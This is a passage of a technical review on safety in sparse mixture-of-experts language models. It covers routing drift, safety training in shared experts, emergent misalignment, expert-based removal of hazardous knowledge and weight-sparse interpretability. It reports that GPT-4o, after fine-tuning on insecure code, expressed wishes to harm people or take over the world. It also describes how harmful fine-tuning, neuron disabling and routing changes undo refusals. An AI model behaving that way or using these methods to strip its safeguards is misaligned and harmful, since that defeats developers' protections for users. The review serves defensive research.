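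*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a difference in routing should count as a fault only if restoring the old routes recovers performance. The researchers scrambled the router's scores in merged versions of OLMoE, which combine the parameters of several fine-tuned models, and then replayed the routes from before the scrambling. Replay recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points of accuracy on science questions when four of the 16 layers were scrambled, and 26.6 to 32.8 points when all 16 were. With only one layer scrambled, there was no reliable gain. When a merged model's routing differs from a source model's without deliberate scrambling, the old routes may no longer suit the merged experts.

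Zhang and colleagues changed models' refusals with little change in routing, so safety can change without much routing drift. But a change in routing can be enough to alter behaviour. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports that training only OLMoE's router made the model behave differently on particular inputs. Drift is probably one of several ways fine-tuning weakens a sparse model's refusals, and its share of the weakening probably depends on the model and on which parameters the user trains.

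### Building safety into the shared experts

If changes in routing can undermine safety, a developer could try to build safety into parts of the model that routing does not affect. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains it into the shared experts, which run on every token. This training happens before release, so the protection does not depend on later users cooperating.

Meng and colleagues first checked whether shared experts already contribute to safety. They compared each neuron's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and counted the neuron as safety-critical if the difference was more than two standard deviations above the average for its module. The proportion of safety-critical neurons in shared experts was 63% of that in routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, and between 86% and 89% in DeepSeekMoE-16B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B. They argue that shared experts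 make up for this lower density by running on every token.

These densities are less informative than they look. The threshold is relative to each module's own average, so almost any module will contain some neurons that pass it. If the differences were just normally distributed noise, about 4.5% of neurons would pass. We should therefore expect roughly similar densities in shared and routed experts even if neither had any special role in safety. The evidence for the method comes from what happens after training.

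SEAL uses LoRA to adjust only the shared experts, which amounts to between 0.06% and 0.25% of each model's parameters. It trains the model on about 41,000 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prefer the safe one. The table shows attack success rates in percent, first for the original model and then with SEAL. For the fine-tuning test, Meng and colleagues trained every model on 300 harmful examples. General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness.

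| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 / 15.6 | 66.4 / 57.5 | 86.9 / 74.3 | 49.9 / 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 / 8.5 | 70.1 / 46.8 | 94.1 / 86.5 | 43.9 / 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 / 2.4 | 53.6 / 33.8 | 77.8 / 48.9 | 61.5 / 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8 / 1.1 | 31.9 / 24.0 | 53.2 / 47.1 | 69.6 / 69.2 |

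SEAL helped in every case, but it helped least after harmful fine-tuning. With SEAL, DeepSeekMoE-16B complied with only 8.5% of plain harmful requests, but its attack success rate was 86.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Across the fine-tuning tests, SEAL cut attack success by 6 to 29 points. The paper's headline figure, a cut of up to 60 points, comes from a different test, in which the attacker disables neurons in DeepSeekMoE-16B's routed experts without retraining the model. Testing fine-tuning on harmless data, which is what most users have, would also be useful.

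A variant called SEAL++ also discourages changes to the neurons already identified as safety-critical during training. After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-35B was 33.8% with SEAL++, compared with 47.1% with plain SEAL. GLM-4.7-Flash did worse with the variant, at 58.5% compared with 48.9%. It also lost 1.4 points of general ability with SEAL++, the largest loss in these tests.

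#### Shared experts compared with routed ones

Training on 41,000 extra safety examples may make any model safer, whichever parameters are trained. To check whether location matters, Meng and colleagues gave the same training to routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE. Training a similar number of parameters in the routed experts lowered the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 27.5% to 22.2%, and training four to five times as many lowered it to 18.8%. SEAL++ on the shared experts lowered it to 13.1%, so location did matter in this model. They did not test attention in this comparison, though it also runs on every token and might work just as well.

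Training the shared experts together with three highly ranked routed experts worked better still, with a rate of 8.2%. When an attacker also disabled neurons in both kinds of expert, the rate was 4.8%, compared with 25.9% for training the routed experts alone. The abstract of *SEAL* describes this as a combination with router-level protection, but the experiment combined two ways of training experts, and the paper leaves the combination with methods such as SafeMoE to future work. The 4.8% comes from one model and applies to plain requests. With jailbreaks, the same combination had a rate of 48.1%.

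How well SEAL works depends on how much of the model is shared. Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert is as wide as the four routed experts it runs with combined. Qwen3.5-35B's shared expert is less than a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5-MoE's, and SEAL could backfire on this model. When the attacker disabled neurons in its routed experts, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests was 13.2% with SEAL and 5.9% without it. Meng and colleagues suggest that most of this model's safety is in its routed experts and that training the shared expert disturbed it.

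Many sparse models, including OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral, have no shared experts, so SEAL can't protect them. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 do have shared experts, but these are only one of the seven experts that run in each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two of the 18 in K3. That leaves SEAL a smaller share of the active experts to work with than in Qwen1.5-MoE.

### Emergent misalignment in sparse models

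Besides weakening refusal, fine-tuning can cause what Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, including wishes to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the widely cited 20% rate of such answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

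A sparse model might contain such damage better than a dense one. Training on code mostly adjusts the experts that the router picks for code, and the router may send a question about the model's wishes to other experts. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that emergent misalignment comes from superposition, in which a network stores concepts in overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If insecure code lies along (1, 0) and malice along (0.8, 0.6), a push of one unit towards insecure code moves the network 0.8 units towards malice. If the directions were perpendicular, the same push would not move it towards malice at all. Routing might therefore limit this spread if it reduces superposition, as it seems to in toy models. However, attention and any shared experts process every token, and fine-tuning usually changes at least one of them, which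 weakens both arguments.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tests whether sparsity reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral-8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, and found less misalignment in the sparser models. They suggest that developers could use sparsity to contain it.

#### What three models can show

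Mixtral leaves 75% of its experts unused on each token, gpt-oss-20b 87.5% and Qwen3-30B 93.8%. With only three models, any unrelated trait has a one in three chance of ranking them in the same order as sparsity or in exactly the reverse order. The number of active parameters does so, at about 13 billion for Mixtral, 3.6 billion for gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 billion for Qwen3-30B, and so does the number of experts per layer. Mixtral is also by far the oldest of the three, and comes from the family that did worst in the GSM8K tests by Yan and colleagues. The result is compatible with a protective effect of sparsity, but it would look the same if newer models simply had better safety training.

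Chance can also affect the results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. Five models showed emergent misalignment, three of them in only one of the two runs. A ranking of three models could easily change if the researchers repeated the experiment.

#### Larger sparse models

Schreiber and Goldstein also provide the broadest follow-up. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10, and compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. This comparison controls for the harm that any fine-tuning on code would cause. The table gives the results for six of the models, all instruction-tuned except the base Llama.

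| Model | Routed experts chosen | Total parameters | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 20 billion | no |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 of 128 | 30 billion | no |
| Llama-3.1-70B | dense | 70 billion | in one run of two |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 120 billion | no |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 235 billion | in both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 of 256 | 671 billion | in both runs |

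Sparsity does not predict these results. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B use the same fraction of their experts and come from the same developer, yet only the larger one became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both leave 96.9% of their routed experts unused for each token, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned. It showed the largest effect, scoring 3.1 and 4.4 points lower in its two runs than the copies trained on secure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that alignment fell after insecure-code training in Qwen3-235B and in Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token.

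Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between total parameters and misalignment was 0.67. But every open model they tested above 70 billion parameters was sparse, so we can't tell from their data whether a dense model with 235 billion parameters would have done better or worse. They also chose a different learning rate for each model, and such settings can greatly affect the results. In a LessWrong forum post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports that emergent misalignment depends strongly on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, and hardly at all on model size or family. This contradicts Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion about size and is another reason to distrust comparisons between a few models trained in a few ways.

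A proper test would start from models that differ only in sparsity, fine-tune them with identical settings and repeat each run several times. It should also vary which parts the fine-tuning changes, since the argument for containment applies to routed experts but not to attention. Until someone runs such a test, developers should not count on sparsity as a safeguard, and the results for the largest sparse models suggest that fine-tuning can easily overcome any protection it gives.

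Stopping training early is a better-tested remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that most models learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Early stopping failed when the training data more closely resembled the harmful behavior. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no stopping point prevented this while keeping 90% of what the model had learned.

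## Controlling a capability by removing or withholding experts

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge to do so, which is why fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples can be enough to undo its refusals. Releasing a model that lacks the knowledge would be safer. Modular models could make this practical, which is the strongest safety argument for them. If all of a model's knowledge about dangerous pathogens were stored in one module, its developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for vaccine researchers.

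*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the ideal as a separate model for each group of users, trained on data that leaves out whatever that group should not have. Such a model has nothing hidden to recover, but five groups would need five full training runs.

Most experts in an ordinary MoE model do other work besides their main function, so developers can't rely on them as ready-made removable modules. A developer who wants a removable module has to force the relevant knowledge into it.

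### Choosing where a model stores what it learns

In ordinary training, each example adjusts every parameter that helped process it. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, multiplies those adjustments by a mask that depends on the kind of data, where one lets an adjustment through and zero blocks it. The model still uses all its parameters to make the prediction.

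Suppose a prediction depends on the sum of two weights, r = 1 and f = 0, and training on a biology example would normally raise each by 0.1. If the mask is zero for r and one for f, only f changes, to 0.1. Setting f back to zero after training removes what the model learned from the example.

A developer who wants to leave biology out of the training data has to find it first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Gradient routing handles missed examples better than filtering does because of an effect called absorption. Once some parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates those same parameters. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a language model learned from the word "California" to a single number in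 each token's vector. The same number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the routing was not applied to those words.

#### Removing biology from a small model

Shilov and colleagues refined the method into selective gradient masking (SGTM) and used it to pretrain a dense model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. When training on articles labelled as biology, they updated only these reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles, some of which contained unlabelled biology. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

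At any given loss on general topics, the resulting model predicted biology text worse than a model trained without the biology articles. It also did worse than a model whose training data left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Reaching the same general loss took about 5 to 6% more computation.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology to bring the model back to an ordinary model's level, as it did for the most strictly filtered model. A model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a standard method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for unwanted text, needed only 13 million. The SGTM model was harder to retrain partly because it was slightly weaker overall. In the later stages of fine-tuning, it relearned biology about as fast as a model with the same general loss that had been filtered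 only for biology.

To measure how much knowledge leaked into the other parameters, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. For a model with 64 million parameters, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the Spanish text. The remaining parameters learned as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny and dense, and the experiments tested the removal of Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles, not dangerous knowledge.

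### One training run, several versions

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues presented in July 2026, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Next to the ordinary feed-forward network in each layer, called the core, it places a small extra network for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the extra modules, and each mᵢ is a switch set to one or zero. The core's switch is always on. During training, the label on the data sets the other switches, and after training the developer sets them. GRAM is therefore not a mixture of experts in the usual sense. It has no learned router, and the same modules process every token.

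A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. In the main experiment, each such batch updated the module but had only a half chance of updating the core's shared parameters, so the core still learned something from virology text. On general text, a randomly chosen module was active a fifth of the time, which trained the core to work both with and without the modules.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared models by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary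 model did 60% of the way through its training.

GRAM closely matched five separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the total training compute. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, its average ratio was 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for the filtered models. On one of the topics it was meant to lose, the ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.65. Both of these last ratios are far from zero because much of the skill needed to predict a story is general English. "Removing" a topic here means making the model about as good at it as a model that was never trained on it.

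With four modules, a developer can choose any of 16 combinations from the same run, and switching on all four did not hurt performance on virology. GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when half the training data had no labels. Its average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, which left the unlabelled text in the training data.

#### How far the result extends

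Roland and colleagues tested seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each time keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM performed similarly to the filtered models at every size, and the gap between removed and kept subjects widened with size for both. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored unexpectedly high on virology, which they attribute to their training settings.

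A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a LoRA correction for each subject. The results also stayed close to those of the filtered models at every size, but they got worse when the researchers switched on several corrections together, and the method lost its advantage when labels were missing. Keeping sensitive text away from the shared parameters may therefore matter more than the form of the module.

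The test of whether removed knowledge could return was also mild, because it used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning per subject. Roland and colleagues did not test how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning affects the separation, and every model that people use goes through one or both.

### Unlearning inside existing experts

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place from the start of training. The largest open MoE models are already finished, with hazardous knowledge spread through them. Developers could instead try to make the existing experts forget. A common approach is to train the model to minimise

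−L_forget + λ · L_retain

where L_forget is the loss on the text to be forgotten, L_retain is the loss on general text, and λ sets how strongly to protect general ability.

Unlearning works worse on sparse models than on dense ones. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied four unlearning methods to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and general knowledge with MMLU. Guessing scores 25% on either test. One method, which raises the loss on hazardous text, brought Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score close to guessing, but its MMLU score fell from 60% to 34%. Training only the routers or only the experts did no better.

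The cause is a shortcut through the router, like the one that can undermine safety training. Training can send hazardous text to experts that lack the hazardous knowledge instead of damaging the experts that hold it. Zhuang and colleagues found that the selection of experts for hazardous text drifted steadily away from the original ones. Training then damaged the newly chosen experts and left much of the knowledge intact in the original ones. Freezing the router didn't prevent this, because changes in earlier layers alter the vectors that the router receives.

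SEUF finds the expert that the router weights most heavily on the hazardous text, trains only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty that keeps the expert selected. Combined with RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, it left the MMLU score at 53.5%, compared with 35.6% for RMU alone, with slightly better forgetting. Training the shared experts as well made the results worse, since every token depends on them.

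#### Knowledge left behind in the old experts

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, directly tested whether the knowledge survives unlearning. They forced the model to use the experts it would originally have chosen for each hazardous question, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 37%. With SEUF, it rose from 25% to 33%, which suggests that treating one expert leaves knowledge in others.

Their own method blocks router changes that would alter which experts are chosen for general text, and lets training adjust all the experts. Forcing the old routes then raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. With RMU as the underlying method, accuracy on general questions was 65%, compared with 35% without the constraint and 58% with SEUF. Freezing the router left general accuracy at 32%, so freezing it is not enough to keep routing stable.

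Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found another problem. General text can protect an expert only when the router sends it there. The gradient for one expert is

−p_f · g_f + λ · p_r · g_r

where p_f and p_r are the shares of hazardous and general tokens that reach it, and g_f and g_r are the average gradients from those tokens. If an expert runs on 30% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones, the pressure to forget has 15 times the weight of the protection when λ is 1. Raising λ to 15 would fix this expert but could stop others from forgetting anything.

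TRACE trains only the experts that hazardous text activates unusually often, and it gives extra weight to the general tokens that reach them. The table shows scores in percent, with WMDP averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Standard unlearning | 25.6 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
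| SEUF | 26.1 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
| Heavily used experts only | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| TRACE | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

Most of the improvement over standard unlearning comes from choosing which experts to train, and the extra weighting adds one or two points. The result conflicts with that of Zhuang and colleagues, who found that unlearning several experts did more damage than unlearning one. Their comparison used a method that trains the model only to forget, which may explain the greater damage.

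Careful unlearning can therefore keep most of a sparse model's general ability. But it works by overwriting parameters that stay in the released model, and later training can overwrite them again.

### Adding experts in order to remove them

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, a different approach to finished MoE models. REX adds new experts, concentrates the hazardous knowledge in them, and then deletes them. Jin, Ma and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, separately for biology and cybersecurity. In the version of Qwen3.5 they used, each of the 40 layers has 256 routed experts, and each token runs through 8 of them plus a shared expert.

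REX measures how often each expert runs on hazardous text and on general text, then scores the expert by the difference. An expert that runs on 20% of hazardous tokens and 5% of general ones scores 15 points. REX copies the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer, along with their rows of the router, and weakens the originals. For biology in Qwen3.5, it scaled the originals by half.

REX then trains the enlarged model on both kinds of text, using masks like those in SGTM. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the original ones. Both also update the router, while attention and the shared expert stay frozen. The model can't select the new experts for general text, so the original experts learn to process it without them.

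Two penalties steer the router during this stage. One depends on z, the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts. For biology in Qwen3.5, it is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

The penalty on hazardous text is 0.9 when the new experts receive 60% of the routing weight and zero once they receive 75%. The other penalty, on general text, keeps the new experts' scores below that of the eighth-ranked original expert, so the router would not pick them even if it could. After this training, the new experts' share of the routing weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models.

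"Relocation" only loosely describes what happened in Qwen3.5. For that model, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so these experts remained near-copies of their source experts. They held the knowledge from the start, and training then weakened it in the original experts and redirected the router.

Finally, REX deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers to remove what is left of the capability. A developer who wants to fine-tune the model before release puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model, and deletes them again. The developer can give the complete version to authorised users and release the reduced one to the public.

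#### The results for biology

The table shows Qwen3.5's scores in percent before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. Among the usable rival methods, RMU had removed the most biology capability before fine-tuning.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | MMLU before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
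| REX, with the added experts | 80.8 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| REX, without the added experts | 32.4 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 82.0 |

In the abstract's main result, deleting the experts lowers WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and changes MMLU by less than 3. This compares the second and third rows, the same model with and without its added experts, and shows that those experts carry the hazardous knowledge. The comparison leaves out the earlier steps, which had already lowered MMLU. Across the whole method, MMLU falls 5.2 points, from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2%.

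RMU alone did not lower the MMLU score, but fine-tuning restored most of the model's biology ability. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. REX's score rose by only 10.4 points under the same fine-tuning.

Jin and colleagues also measured the effects of deletion and cleanup separately. Before fine-tuning, deletion alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 62.9%, while the same RMU cleanup applied to the original model lowered it to 41.6%. The cleanup had the larger effect at first, but that effect mostly did not last. When they fine-tuned the reduced model directly, without putting the added experts back, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost the same as after deletion alone. Intern-S2 behaved similarly, ending at 64.6% compared with 64.3% for deletion alone. In Gemma 4, some of the cleanup's effect survived.

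That test is the closest to what happens after a public release. People who download the reduced model don't have the added experts, so they can't fine-tune it in the way that kept the score at 42.8%. A score of 63.0% is well below the 78.3% for RMU, but it is a much weaker result than the headline result. Jin and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who fine-tunes the public model on biology, which would probably restore more of the capability.

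The reduction in capability was more durable for cybersecurity. REX lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Cyber score from 57.6% to 28.2%, and direct fine-tuning of the reduced model raised it only to 35.9%. In Gemma 4, however, deleting the cybersecurity experts before fine-tuning lowered scores on both WMDP-Cyber and school mathematics by 9.5 points, so removing experts did not always affect only the targeted capability.

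A control experiment on Intern-S2 supports the claim that it matters which experts are deleted. Deleting the added experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9% on average. However, the nine baselines were all general methods and did not include SEUF, GRIP or TRACE.

### Knowledge and traits that resist separation

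Some hazardous knowledge is also useful, so no choice of modules can separate the two. After REX removed the biology experts from Qwen3.5, the model's average score on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its average on the other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Any method that removes the knowledge thoroughly seems to cause this damage. In Gemma 4, RMU and REX reduced WMDP-Bio scores to similar levels, and the model then scored 60.4% with RMU and 59.8% with REX on the same ten subjects. A public model without dangerous biology may therefore be a worse assistant for nurses and biology students, which makes the version for authorised users more important. That version has to stay secure, since anyone who stole it would have the whole capability.

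Knowledge also remains in the parts that every token uses. Deleting REX's biology experts left Qwen3.5 with about two thirds of its above-chance score. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the original experts and to parts that their training never adjusted, such as attention and the shared expert. Masking from the start of pretraining leaves less of the knowledge behind, at least in small models, but it requires training a new model. Even if the removal is complete, a user can paste the missing information into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this and regard the method as one of several layers of defence.

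Honesty is a harder case because it is not a body of knowledge. A truthful answer and a lie about a drug draw on the same facts, so deleting those facts would remove the ability to give either. A developer would also need examples labelled as dishonest to confine dishonesty to a module, but nobody can label the lies that go undetected, which matter most. Absorption might help if a few labels were enough. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to move to two kinds of square in a grid, using a separate module for each. Removing one module steered the agent towards the other goal, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. This shows that gradient routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge, but two destinations in a grid are much easier to tell apart than honest and dishonest reasoning.

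Refusal and honesty are also traits that developers want to keep. SteerMoE showed that changing which experts run can weaken refusal, and putting refusal in its own module would make it even easier to remove. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use unlearning to remove a model's safety behaviour while leaving its harmful abilities intact.

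## Transformers with mostly zero weights

Removing an expert is a crude form of control, because each expert contains millions of weights (the numbers that connect its neurons) and nobody knows what most of them do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers in which nearly every weight is zero, in an attempt to make single connections understandable.

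Almost all the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are nonzero, so it is not sparse in this sense. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, or a million connections. Splitting the neurons into ten experts and running one leaves 100,000 connections in use, but each active neuron still has all 1,000 inputs. Keeping only one weight in 1,000 instead leaves about one connection per neuron for every token. Running fewer experts reduces the amount of computation, whereas zero weights make the computation easier to follow, because a neuron with few connections has less room to mix concepts through superposition.

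### Training the model and finding a circuit

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code, starting with all the weights nonzero. After each update, their method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training still calculates an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

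The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. A circuit consists of nodes joined by edges, which are nonzero weights. A node is a neuron, a channel inside attention, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of a token's vector.

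For each task, every node was given an on/off switch, and the switches were trained to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible. A switched-off node stays at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### Two circuits, step by step

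A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark, but it must close with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two types.

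Second, an attention step much later in the model copies the type to the end of the string. Attention scores each earlier token by multiplying a number from the current token (the query) by a number from the earlier one (the key). It then averages a third number (the value) over the tokens, giving more weight to those with high scores. In this circuit the query is constant, the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the type neuron. If the opening mark receives 95% of the attention, the result is about 0.95 when its type is +1 and about −0.95 when its type is −1, and the model predicts a double or single mark accordingly.

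Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long nested lists would cause errors, and they did, even with the whole network running. They also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted a failure on new text, which is the kind of check a trustworthy explanation should pass.

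### Smaller circuits, but not always the model's own

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a comparable pretraining loss. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, because they still worked with every other node frozen. They were also necessary, because performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit.

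These tests do not fully establish that a circuit shows how the model normally works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

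Some circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new sentences. Drori searched for circuits using sentences about a man and a woman, in which the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person named. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, apparently because they had learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender.

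Drori blames the search method, not weight-sparse training. The replication also set unused nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on a similar search, so researchers should measure it again with a method that rejects circuits the model does not use.

### Reading individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time in the complete model instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

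A good rule covers the places where the weight matters and no others. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 2 units, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 9 units, the other places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so this rule scores 80% and passes the 75% threshold. A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically.

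The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule, first on one new sample of text and then under a stricter test that uses ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The gap between them is large under the strict test, but even in the sparse models at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed it. Some of those weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since the rules mostly use a word and its immediate neighbours and cannot refer to meaning. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The pass rates vary by up to about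 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

### The price in computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula. If the ratio held at that scale, training a weight-sparse model of similar ability would take at least 10²⁷ operations.

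Current chips cannot easily skip multiplications by zero when the zeros are scattered among the weights. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units, which process large solid blocks of numbers, and only about 60 trillion on its other units. Idle experts do not have this problem because the chip skips their weights in whole blocks. Training takes extra computation because the method calculates updates for the zero weights too.

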